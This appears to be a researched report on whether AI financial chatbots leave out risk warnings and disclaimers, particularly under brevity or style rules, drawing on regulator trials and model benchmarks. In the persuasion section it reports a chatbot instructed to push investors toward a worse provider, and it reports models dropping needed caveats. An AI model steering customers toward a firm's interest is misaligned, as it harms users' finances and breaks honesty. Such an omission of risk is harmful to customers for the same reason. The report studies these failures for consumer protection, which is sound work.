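Even customers who notice a charge may not complain. In comments on the FTC's 2018 announcement of the LendingClub case, one borrower wrote that the company had taken the fee without their knowledge, while two others wrote that they had understood or expected it. These comments can't show what share of borrowers was misled, because they come only from people who chose to comment.

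Enforcement agencies have limited staff and tend to choose practices that affected many people and left good evidence. A disclosure missing from only some chats is hard to pursue, especially if the firm didn't keep the chats. So the lack of penalties is weak evidence that chatbots rarely leave out disclosures.

### Tests by consumer groups

Measuring how often omissions happen requires asking an assistant a set of questions and grading every answer, including those no customer would have complained about. The UK consumer group Which? ran a broad test of this kind in 2025. It asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and its experts graded the answers on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

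One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, a deliberate error, since the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure, so a user who followed their answers could have paid in too much.

The Which? scores can't be converted into an omission rate because they combine several qualities, and the 40 questions covered five subjects, an average of only eight each. The test also covered general-purpose tools, whose answers usually don't trigger a financial firm's disclosure duties. Banks' own assistants are harder for outsiders to test because many work only for logged-in customers.

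Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has published a standard for AI financial products that an auditor could use, but it includes no test results. It requires a product that makes a specific recommendation to give the recommendation's main basis and material limitations, and at least one alternative, in the same answer and without being asked. Generic lines such as "this is not investment advice" don't meet the requirement on their own, and neither do documents the customer received when opening the account.

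This standard is stricter than most disclosure law, but it doesn't require long answers. An assistant could write, "Its ten-year record is good, but this fund can lose value, so keep money you'll need soon in savings." Those 19 words include a basis, a limitation and an alternative. They would still fall short of the full standard, which also requires the reasoning behind a recommendation and an indication of the product's confidence level or how current its data are.

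Regulators could test assistants that consumer groups can't access. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the FCA planned to test how firms use AI. If those tests include customer-facing answers, they could produce the first figures on how often regulated firms' assistants omit mandatory risk disclosures.

### WildSEEK's test of disclaimers

In the largest of these tests, an academic study titled *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots about sensitive subjects such as health, law and money. They classed 888 as economic or financial. They then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1 on the questions, with and without web search.

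One criterion, called overreliance, is whether a model adds a disclaimer or refers the user to a professional when its answer needs one. An answer fails if it gives personal, high-stakes guidance with neither, but one that only explains a general concept, such as what a mortgage is, passes without a disclaimer.

The researchers separated factual questions from analytical ones, which call for advice, comparison or judgement. Without web search, the models failed the disclaimer criterion on 7.3% of factual questions and 21.3% of analytical ones. Averaged across the two types, the failure rate for disclaimers was the highest of the six criteria they graded this way. The table gives the rates for each model.

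| Model | Factual, no search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.7% | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.8% | 19.1% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.4% | 24.7% | 26.2% |

All three models left out needed disclaimers much more often on analytical questions, and 615 of the 888 financial questions were analytical. At the average rate for each question type, about 17% of answers to the financial questions would lack a needed disclaimer. This is a rough guess, because disclaimers may be more or less common in answers about money than in answers about health or relationships. The financial category is also broad and includes a question about common mistakes in job interviews.

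Web search reduced failures on analytical questions for Gemini and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.4, but Claude failed slightly more often with search. A firm therefore can't rely on access to more documents to make a model add the right caveat.

The grading is the weakest part of the evidence. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers, and Ceron and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 222 answers, of which only 35 concerned disclaimers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two human graders' agreement about disclaimers was 0.44 before they discussed their differences and 0.80 afterwards. The judge matched the human grades on either 74% or 80% of the 35 answers. The correct figure is unclear because the captions on the results for two candidate judges appear to be swapped. The judge therefore got seven or nine of the 35 wrong, so the exact failure rates are uncertain.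 The gap between factual and analytical questions is more reliable because it is large and appeared in every model.

In one published example, a user asked whether a national limit on daily betting would reduce gambling. The answer was annotated as lacking a proper disclaimer, although the question was about public policy and the answer gave no personal guidance. Another example, about retirement planning, fits the criterion better. The model suggested planning to age 90 or 95 and spending 3% to 3.5% of savings a year instead of 4%, without telling the user to check this against their own circumstances.

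The criterion also differs from a disclosure requirement. "This fund has returned 8% a year, but speak to a financial adviser first" might pass even though it doesn't mention the risk of loss. The study's criterion on vulnerable users is closer to requiring a risk warning. An answer fails it by presenting high-risk activity, such as trading with borrowed money, without acknowledging that this is unsuitable for people who can't afford losses. The models failed this criterion on 8.0% of factual questions and 10.6% of analytical ones, but it also covers health and other subjects.

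## What customers take from long and short disclosures

A disclosure can appear on the screen without informing the reader. In an online trial by the FCA, some participants browsed pages for two investments, each with the usual small-print line, "Your capital is at risk". About a third of them later said that neither page had a warning. The omission rate for those pages would still have been zero, because both included the warning. Only studies of readers can find failures like this, and most of the large studies have used web pages, not chats.

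### Trials of warning wording

*Going beyond 'capital at risk'* (Delias, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) describes the FCA trial, which had 14,250 participants. Each person saw a mock-up page for shares with the standard warning, then a page for crowdfunding or cryptoassets on which the warning varied. One group saw the standard line in larger type on a red background. Other groups saw a 21-word warning, in the same style, that they could lose all their money and were unlikely to be protected if something went wrong. A link offered a more detailed, two-minute explanation. Most of these groups also saw an extra opening line, such as "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all your money".

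The 21-word warning, with or without an opening line, raised the chance of answering a comprehension question correctly by 6 to 10 percentage points. Larger type and a red background alone produced a smaller gain for crowdfunding and none for cryptoassets. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022), which summarises the FCA's research, reports that no version of the crowdfunding warning clearly beat the others. Going from five words to 21 helped readers, but adding about ten more made no measurable difference. This is useful evidence about length, although the extra words also changed what the warning covered.

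Only 48% of participants opened the link. Customers who are busy choosing an investment probably click less often, since the study participants had little else to do on the page. In the crowdfunding groups, people who didn't open the link still did better on questions that the visible warning answered, but showed no consistent gain on questions that only the linked text answered. This comparison is weaker than the main result because people who click may differ from people who don't. Still, a firm that uses layered disclosure should assume that many customers will read only the first layer.

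The FCA later prescribed a warning much like the one that begins "Don't invest unless", along with a 12-word version for formats with tight character limits. No group in the trial saw the opening line alone, so firms can't use the results to judge how much less customers understand from the short version.

The new crowdfunding warnings also made shares look less risky to some people. In the crowdfunding part of the trial, 59% of people who saw only standard warnings gave shares a risk score of at least 6 out of 10. In some groups that saw a stronger warning about crowdfunding, 46% did. Many people in those groups also missed the standard warning on the page for shares. Delias and colleagues suggest that the two-product design may have exaggerated the contrast, and an earlier FCA study found no such effect. But customers often ask a chatbot to compare two products, and a strong warning about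 one could make the other look safer than it is.

The FCA's research gives little reason to expect that making chatbot customers type or tap something before continuing improves their understanding. In a second experiment, with 4,008 people, most of the gain in comprehension came from a short question-and-answer summary of the main risks, while tick boxes and text boxes added little. Such steps can still change behaviour. In a third experiment, with 8,094 people, more than half of the control group certified themselves as wealthy or experienced enough for high-risk investments, although only about 16% of people in a separate survey reported that they qualified. Fewer people certified themselves when they had to tick the criteria they met and give evidence for them.

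### Longer warnings that encourage investing

A longer warning can lead people to take more risk. Quispe-Torreblanca and Gathergood (2024), in *How Do Risk Warnings Impact Investment Choice?*, asked 2,760 people in the UK to divide an imaginary £10,000 between cash, shares and funds. People who saw a standard warning put about £5,100 into shares and funds. The figure rose to £5,600 when the warning added that such investments usually return more than cash over five years or longer, and to £5,800 when it also included a graph. TISA, an industry body for savings and investment firms, helped fund the study.

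In a second round, the researchers tested further messages on 3,639 people. A message about gradual investing led people to spread about £830 more of their £10,000 over the year. A message about how easily investors can withdraw their money had no effect, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to think of a seven-year investment. An extra sentence seems to work when it concerns a choice the reader is about to make.

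The same researchers then tested the idea on a stockbroker's website with Neil Stewart of Warwick Business School. Their registry entry, *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior* (Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, 2024), describes a five-week trial that randomly assigned visitors to one of three warnings, but it has no results. The results come from slides for a talk, *Financial policy from behavioural science collaborations in the field* (Stewart, 2026), which list the paper as an unpublished manuscript.

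The standard warning had 22 words. A 49-word version put two sentences about the benefits of long-term investing before the risk of loss, and a 74-word version added that shares had beaten cash in 91% of ten-year periods. According to Stewart, the longer warnings led more existing customers to open a stocks and shares ISA. Six months later, new accounts held an average of about £13,500 in the standard group and £24,500 in the 74-word group.

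The £11,000 difference is very uncertain. It comes from 782 new accounts, and the data are consistent with anything between roughly £800 and £21,000. It also covers only people who opened an account. If the longer warning persuaded more wealthy customers to do so, average balances would rise even if nobody invested more than they otherwise would have. The results for existing ISAs avoid this problem. In those accounts, the longer warnings raised the proportion held in shares by only one to two percentage points, from about 29%.

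These trials measured how much people invested, and investing more is good only for customers who can afford to wait and to lose money. Given the results, a firm keen to sell investments might prefer a long warning to a short one. The 74-word version mentions the risk of loss last, after 53 words of mostly good news. If a model condensed the warning or a token limit cut it off, the customer could easily get the encouragement without the mention of risk.

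It is still unknown whether the order of information matters to readers. Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2025) registered a survey of 4,000 people, *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms*, in which one group would see the risk of loss first. The survey would also test participants' knowledge of the stock market afterwards. The registry has no results, and Stewart still described the survey as planned in slides from May 2026.

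### The case against relying on disclosure

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, have argued that disclosure does much less for customers than lawmakers assume. Their joint report, *Disclosure* (2019), draws on a decade of case studies from Australia, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. ASIC said disclosure should no longer be "the default consumer protection".

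One argument against relying on disclosures is that financial decisions are complicated, some firms deliberately make them more so, and simpler wording doesn't simplify a complicated product. Disclosures also compete for attention, and few people read them. Their effects vary by person and situation, and they sometimes do harm. For these reasons, Karen Chester, ASIC's deputy chair, wanted firms to share responsibility with consumers, according to Money Management's *ASIC*.

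The FCA's later trial supports much of this. Participants advised an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 towards a £20,000 house deposit and planned to buy within a couple of years. Even with the most effective warning, over 60% recommended putting some of the money into the high-risk investment just after reading that the friend could lose all of it.

Evidence from real customers is also discouraging, though it concerns explanations of a recommendation rather than risk warnings. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) studied 4,645 contracts with a French robo-adviser that gives each customer a risk score and a matching portfolio. About half of the customers saw a bar chart of the factors behind their score, such as how long they planned to invest, and what was typical of people with the same score. The rest saw only the recommendation.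 The chart had no statistically significant effect on how often customers accepted the recommendation, and it didn't make them use the platform more.

However, acceptance is a poor measure of understanding, because a customer who understands a recommendation better may have good reason to reject it. The French trial gives firms little reason to expect that explanations will increase sales, but it does not show whether the customers learned anything.

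The counterargument to ASIC and AFM is that short, specific warnings shown when people are choosing do change what they know and, to a lesser degree, what they do. In the FCA trial, people who saw standard warnings suggested that a friend put an average of £1,608 into cryptoassets. The new warnings cut that amount by about a quarter to a third. Many customers also don't know the basic facts. Hayes and colleagues cite research in which 45% of new investors who made their own decisions didn't know that losing some money was a risk of investing.

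Much of the disagreement is about what a warning is for. A gain of 6 to 10 points for 16 extra words is a good result if the purpose is to make sure customers know they could lose money, but the warning mostly failed if the purpose is to stop people putting a house deposit into crowdfunding. The FCA's researchers accept this and recommend warnings as one measure among several. ASIC and AFM make a strong case against relying on a risk sentence to protect customers, but that is a weak reason to leave the sentence out of a chat answer, where it takes up very little space.

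### What a conversation changes

Advice can be more persuasive in a chat than on a form, even when it is wrong. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) compared robo-advisers that asked investors the same questions in a chat or on a form. The chats were simpler than those of today's language models, with emojis and stock replies such as "Great, thanks!"

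In one experiment, 154 active investors answered questions about their attitude to risk, either in a chat or on a form, and then received a portfolio that contradicted their answers. Cautious investors got one with a lot of shares, and adventurous investors got one with few. Of those who used the chat, 73.4% accepted the portfolio, compared with 40.0% of those who used the form. Across the experiments, the chat took 288 seconds on average and the form took 162, so saving time doesn't explain the chat's influence.

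Hildebrand and Bergner also tested whether a disclaimer would make people more careful. They told 259 investors that the ideal portfolio had 30% in actively managed funds. The robo-adviser then recommended a higher share, which meant higher annual fees. Before choosing, half the investors saw a prominent notice warning that the advice might rest on partial information and that such a system might serve the interests of the company behind it.

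Investors who used the chat put 44.0% into active funds without the notice and 39.7% with it. Those who used the form put about 33% into them either way. The difference between the two chat groups wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 65 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect. Even if the whole difference was real, the notice reduced the gap between chat and form by only about a third.

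The notice was vague, which may have weakened it. It listed things that "might" be true of any automated adviser and didn't give the extra fee. Investors could have used a sentence stating that fee in pounds, but the experiment didn't include one.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that used a language model. The study was run online from the University of Bayreuth, with a final sample of 3,700 people. Investors decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged a small fee on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged a larger fee on each purchase but only 3% of the final value.

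Which provider was better depended only on the amount invested, not on how the market performed. Someone who invested the maximum ended up with about 2% more money with the better provider. Some investors could ask a chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers. The table shows how many investors chose the better provider.

| Source of advice | Advice promoted the better provider | Advice promoted the worse provider |
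|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose correctly. The chatbot substantially raised or lowered that share, depending on its instructions, and changed more people's choices than human advisers with no financial training did. A smaller group of professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbot's effect.

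Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference. But investors didn't know which choice would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell which provider to be suspicious of. "The bank earns more if you choose Provider A" would have been shorter and more useful, though it might still not have been enough. Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, in which labelling products as sponsored didn't significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence.

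Being able to choose well without advice offered limited protection against bad advice from the chatbot. Among people who had invested enough to make the 3% provider the better choice, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the other provider. Investors most often sent only one message, so a long conversation wasn't needed to influence their choice.

The Bayreuth chatbot was instructed to persuade, so these results show how far a chatbot can sway customers, and an ordinary assistant might sway them much less. A bank's assistant would be similar to the Bayreuth chatbot if its system prompt included an instruction to favour the bank's own funds. In that case, a general notice about conflicts of interest probably wouldn't undo the effect.

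### What people believe about AI and investing

Customers also come to a chat with existing beliefs about AI. In the survey of 5,026 UK adults for his review, Mills found that about 26% trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. One in five were open to AI making decisions for them, and demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices are hard and mistakes are expensive. Greubel and colleagues cite an Opinium survey in which 54% of 836 UK retail investors had used AI to get information about investing.

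Some of that trust rests on the mistaken belief that AI-generated financial information is regulated, which 44% of respondents held in the FCA's survey of investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40. They may have assumed that somebody checks the answers. A person who believes this could reasonably read "The fund has returned 8% a year" as complete, and take the lack of a warning as a sign that none was necessary. The survey didn't test this.

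A disclaimer that corrected the mistake about regulation still wouldn't tell customers that investments can lose money. Surveys can show which beliefs are common, but not whether a sentence in a chat would change those beliefs or affect what customers buy.

### What nobody has tested in a chat

None of these experiments tested customers' understanding of a product's risk warning placed inside a chatbot's answer. The closest ones placed a notice after a scripted chat or described a conflict of interest outside the chatbot's answers.

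| Study | Where people met the disclosure | What the researchers measured | Own money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delias and colleagues | Mock-up web page | Comprehension, perceived risk, advice to a friend | No |
| Quispe-Torreblanca and Gathergood | Survey screen | Division of £10,000 | No |
| Stewart | Stockbroker's website | Accounts opened, balances, holdings | Yes |
| Boulu-Reshef and colleagues | Robo-adviser's sign-up pages | Acceptance of a portfolio | Yes |
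| Hildebrand and Bergner, disclaimer test | Notice after a scripted chat | Share put into active funds | No |
| Greubel and colleagues | Information given by the researchers | Choice of provider | No, but choices affected pay |

The findings on wording probably carry over best to chatbots, because they depend more on what people read than on the page around it. A model asked to condense a fuller warning might produce something like "Your capital is at risk", the phrase that performed worst in the FCA trial. The answer would still pass a check for whether it contained a risk warning.

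It is harder to predict whether customers will read the warning. In a two-sentence answer, it may be half the text, so customers should be less likely to miss it than small print at the bottom of a web page. However, someone who asks about ten funds might see the same warning ten times and stop reading it. These trials didn't test repetition within a conversation.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues found that phone users accepted the recommended portfolio more often than desktop users, with or without an explanation. Customers had chosen their own device, so the phone may not be the cause. But the researchers cite a laboratory study that assigned devices at random and found that phone users were less willing to pay the cost of searching for information that affected their earnings. The small screens that push firms towards short answers may also make customers less likely to open a link to the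 rest.

There is also no evidence here on whether customers understand a warning equally well when it arrives as a second message, when a synthetic voice reads it out, or when they have asked for a one-line answer. Customers who ask for one line could understand the warning better or worse than others, because some will want brevity since they already know the risks, and others because they find financial text hard to follow.

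A regulator or a large firm could settle several of these questions with mock chats, so that no real customer would miss a warning. One group would read "The fund has returned 8% a year" with the risk sentence in the same message, a second group would get the risk sentence a second later, and a third would have to tap a link to see it. Everyone would then answer a question such as "Could £5,000 in this fund be worth less than £5,000 next year?" The FCA's researchers calculated that they needed about 750 people per group to detect differences of six or seven percentage points, so a test of these three placements would need about 2,250.

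## Experiments on models told to be brief

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested directly whether brevity removes risk warnings by asking a chatbot the same financial questions with and without a length limit and comparing the omission rates. Ceron and colleagues varied web search, not length, when they graded disclaimers. *Between the Lines* (2026) tests whether a chatbot slips into giving investment advice over several turns. Its five-point scale gives the best mark to an answer that declines or changes the subject, and rates other answers by how close they come to advice, not by whether they contain a required disclosure.

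The evidence on answer length comes from general questions and medicine. It is fairly strong on whether instructions about brevity and style remove content, but weaker on which content they remove.

### Why a caveat may go first

A language model told to answer in two sentences writes a different answer from the start, because the instruction affects its prediction of the first word. It normally has no long version to cut, unlike a person shortening a letter, who can strike out the least important sentences. Models that produce hidden reasoning before they answer could draft a full version and trim it, but they don't necessarily do so.

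A model told to be brief can easily drop caveats. If a customer asks whether a fund would do better than a savings account, "8% a year" looks like a complete answer, while a warning about losses would look evasive on its own. Some caveats are single words, such as "could" or "about", and the sentence still reads normally without them. Models also learn from headlines and summaries, which often leave out qualifications. These are reasons to expect short answers to omit caveats, but they don't show how often it happens.

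Short answers rarely omit risk warnings for lack of space. "The fund has returned about 8% a year over the past ten years, roughly twice the savings rate" has 18 words and no warning. "The fund has returned about 8% a year over ten years, but you could lose money" includes a warning in 16 words. UK rules would require a fuller warning, but a 20-word limit leaves a model enough room to mention the risk of loss.

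### What happens when a model can't use commas

Rules about style can also shorten an answer, even if they don't mention length. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to start investing in the stock market. They then repeated each question with a trivial rule added, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Other rules banned colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the" or linking words such as "however", and two rules each combined more than one ban.

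The models mostly followed the restrictions, but judge models rated the restricted answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive than unrestricted ones, depending on the model and the judge. A ban on commas cut the average answer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 685 tokens to 297. Rated comprehensiveness fell by 25.9% for this model, 34.7% for a version of Llama about nine times larger, and 31.0% for GPT-4o-mini, the only closed commercial model in the test.

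Ten people with graduate training in science and engineering compared answers from three of the models without knowing about the rules. They found similar losses. Their scores for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their scores for conciseness and readability.

The researchers also checked whether the shorter answers conveyed the same facts, using eight questions and three models. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and looked for them in the restricted one, allowing for paraphrase. The restricted answers were 49.0% as long as the unrestricted ones and contained 49.8% of the claims, so the loss of claims was roughly proportional to the loss of length.

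The 49.8% figure has no baseline for how many claims recur when a model answers the same question twice without any rule. Even then, two answers about how to start investing won't make exactly the same points. Under the ban on lists, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the original claims, and new claims may have replaced many of the missing ones. The true loss of information is therefore probably less than half, and the human ratings are better evidence of it. Required disclosures are different, because an extra fact about index funds can't replace a warning about the risk of loss.

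### A failure of planning

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to write a full answer without commas or could have but didn't. They had three models answer ten questions freely and then rewrite their own answers under a rule. The table shows how much of the original length the rewrites kept.

| Model | Rule given with the question | Free answer first, then a rewrite |
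|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

In one example, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words and seven numbered steps. When the researchers told it to avoid the word "the", it wrote one paragraph of 55 words. When it rewrote the 402-word answer under the same rule, it kept all seven steps and used 323 words.

The researchers conclude that the models can write full answers under these rules but fail to plan them when the rule arrives with the question. As a sign of this, they found that the models were largely set to give a short answer before writing any of it. A simple statistical tool that read a model's internal state just before the first word could predict the answer's length, explaining 51% to 94% of the variation.

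The researchers trace the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Versions of the same models without that training showed only small, inconsistent effects under the same rules, and Qwen's answers improved slightly. The researchers suggest that models learn a few fixed templates for a good answer during assistant training, and give a minimal answer when a rule blocks the usual template.

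The rewriting test is weaker than the table suggests, because it measured length rather than claims, and because the rewriting instruction, unlike the first, also told the models to stay comprehensive. Even so, Qwen's increase from 13% to 59% is too large to fit the idea that it couldn't write such answers.

If the planning explanation is right, a model told to be brief leaves the risk warning out when it plans its answer, rather than cutting it later. Writing in two passes could then fix the omission as well as test the explanation, though the customer would wait longer for a reply.

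### Rules that a bank might write

No bank bans commas, so the researchers also tested four rules that companies do use. GPT-4o judged how much less comprehensive the answers became.

| Rule | Usual reason for it | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a formal, professional tone | Brand guidelines | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Don't open with phrases like "Certainly!" | Saving tokens | −17.6% | −40.4% |
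| Use hedging words and avoid definite claims | Legal compliance | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain, everyday language | Accessibility | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The ban on opening phrases cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113, although it restricted only the first few words of each answer. The losses under the plain-language rule are partly intended, because the rule told the models to avoid technical terms.

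The hedging rule matters most for a financial firm. It required both models to write "may", "might" or "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly, and their answers became about 26% less comprehensive. A compliance department might add such a rule to a system prompt to make answers safer. The chatbot could then write "This fund may involve some risk", which is cautious but less informative than "You could get back less than you put in." Hedging is also wrong for facts the firm knows exactly, such as a $500 fee or a 12.2% APR.

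The study didn't count warnings separately, so the hedged answers may have kept their warnings and lost other details, or lost both. A firm might not notice either way, because a judge model that saw each answer alone detected little of the loss that the wording bans caused.

These results come mostly from small or old models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and four of the other six models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The tested models are far less capable than recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to assistants built on those recent models. The results are more relevant to a bank that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy or to save money.

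### A simple request to be concise

In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested an instruction much closer to what firms write: "provide a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration". They tried this reminder as a defence against prompts that make models produce excessively long and expensive answers. To see whether it harmed ordinary answers, they ran 100 everyday prompts four times on each of nine models, with and without the reminder. A judge model marked each response as a full answer, a partial answer or no answer. The table shows six of the nine models.

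| Model | Full answers without reminder | Full answers with reminder | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% | 94.2% | 1,933 | 1,365 |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 76.8% | 310 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 54.8% | 647 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 85.8% | 45.5% | 1,301 | 152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 47.0% | 465 | 150 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.2% | 32.8% | 950 | 70 |

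Most of the lost full answers became partial ones. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave partial answers 44.0% of the time, up from 6.5%, and failed to answer only 1.3% of the time. Its average answer was 51 tokens, or about 38 words, roughly the length a bank might want from its chatbot. A partial answer is more dangerous than no answer when the missing part is a risk warning, because it still looks usable to the customer.

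GPT-5 is the exception. It may be better at choosing what to keep, which would suggest that newer models have less of a problem. But its output shrank by only 29%, compared with 92% for Gemini, so it may have lost nothing because its answers weren't very short. Its token count probably includes hidden reasoning, so the length of the visible answers is uncertain. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, because no model in it gave answers that were both very short and nearly always complete.

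The judge may also have graded some answers as partial merely because they were short. Human reviewers spot-checked 100 of the grades and mostly agreed with them, which is some reassurance, but the study doesn't record what the partial answers left out. The study supports the general claim that brevity makes answers less complete, without showing that models omit caveats more than other content.

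An earlier benchmark, *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), found that brevity also makes models worse at correcting mistakes. It tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, many of them based on satire or false reports. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. No country had such a plan, so a good answer had to reject the premise. When the system prompt told models to answer briefly, their resistance to such misinformation fell by up to 20%, and the drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 17.

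Newer versions have since replaced most of those models, so the 20% figure mostly describes older ones. The likely reason for the drop, that correcting a false belief takes extra words, still applies to finance. If a customer writes, "This bond fund can't lose money, so does it pay more than my savings account?", the shortest reply is "Yes, it pays 5%." Telling the customer that the fund can lose money takes another sentence, which is both the correction and the risk warning. ChatGPT and Copilot failed to make a similar correction in the Which? test, even without an instruction to be brief.

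### How "possible" becomes definite

An answer can keep a statement but lose its caveat. Doctors write "possible pneumonia" when the evidence is incomplete, so a summary that shortens this to "pneumonia" changes the meaning. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often models do this. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and used software to tag 9,184 findings with the words that showed how certain the doctor was. GPT-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarised the documents for other doctors and rewrote them in plain language for patients.

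The models kept between 33% and 55% of the findings. They turned 38% to 45% of those into definite statements and preserved the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46%. They very rarely made a finding less certain than the doctor had. Multiplying the share of findings kept by the share with unchanged certainty shows that the models preserved only 11% to 24% of all tagged findings at their original certainty, though a good summary should leave some findings out.

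The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that the software had tagged 82% of a sample correctly. About a third of the tagged findings were plain negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and the models are unlikely to have turned many of those into diagnoses. Some of the apparent losses may be rewordings that the measurement missed.

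The models could often recognise uncertainty when asked about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned findings to the correct one of five levels of uncertainty 78.4% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore suspect that the models can interpret qualifying words but give them low priority when condensing a text. This fits the planning explanation, though neither study tested the other's idea.

The researchers also tried a longer prompt that told the models to preserve uncertain statements and not turn them into definite ones. Among the findings the models kept, the share stated with the right level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points but never exceeded 63%. Of the studies here that shorten or restrict answers, only this one included an instruction to protect a caveat, so it is the best available guide to a system prompt that combines "be brief" with "state the risk".

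Shortening can make a tentative financial statement sound definite, as it can with a possible diagnosis. "You may qualify for 12.2% APR" can become "Your rate is 12.2%", and "the fund aims to pay 4%" can become "the fund pays 4%". A standard risk sentence, however, has fixed wording that a firm can supply in full, which may be easier for a model to keep than hundreds of qualifications scattered through medical notes. The clinical results therefore probably overstate how often a model would drop one well-specified warning. They are a better guide to a chatbot that condenses long product documents, where conditions are similarly scattered.

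Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the original certainty in 43% of the findings it retained in summaries for doctors, but in 34% of those it retained in versions for patients. Banks also want plain language, and the UK's Consumer Duty gives them a regulatory reason to use it. A model that simplifies a fund's documents for customers may remove conditions along with the jargon.

### Disclaimers that vanish without a length limit

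A model that omits a disclaimer when told to be brief might have omitted it anyway. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and set no limit on length. They looked for explicit statements that the model isn't a doctor or isn't qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

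The trend is real but less even than those averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication safety. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, added one to 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the 2022 figure. The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so they scored an answer ending with "ask your pharmacist before combining these" the same as one with no caution.

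*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, shows how much that choice matters. The researchers asked 41 models, including recent ones, what they would recommend in 19 mental health cases. Of 35,055 answers, 85% advised seeing a professional, while only 11% stated that the model was an AI, wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified. (Human coders were stricter than the judge model about what counts as such advice, so the 85% may be somewhat high.) GPT-5.6 Sol advised patients and caregivers to see a professional in practically every answer but almost never described itself as unqualified, so Sharma and colleagues' method would give it a score near zero.

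Warnings about specific risks appeared even more consistently. Of 541 answers that mentioned any of three benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that can cause dependence, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or an explanation that the drug wasn't a first choice. The two exceptions came from older models. These results are encouraging for financial disclosures, because a warning that a fund can lose money is more like a warning about dependence than like the statement "I am not a doctor." But the researchers set no system prompt and allowed answers of thousands of tokens, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 539 answers would still include these cautions if limited to two sentences.

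The audit also found large differences between models. Qwen 3.5 Plus said it was not a doctor in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%. The rate sometimes changed sharply between versions of a model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 included the statement in 27% of its answers to patients, and its successor, Kimi K3, in 1%. Updating the model behind a bank's chatbot could cause a similar change.

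Several things other than length could remove a disclaimer:

- People who rate answers during training may dislike repetitive boilerplate, and the model learns to leave it out.
- A developer may decide that a notice elsewhere in the app is enough.
- The model may replace a general disclaimer with more useful advice, such as which professional to see.
- The wording of the question may suggest that the user is an expert.

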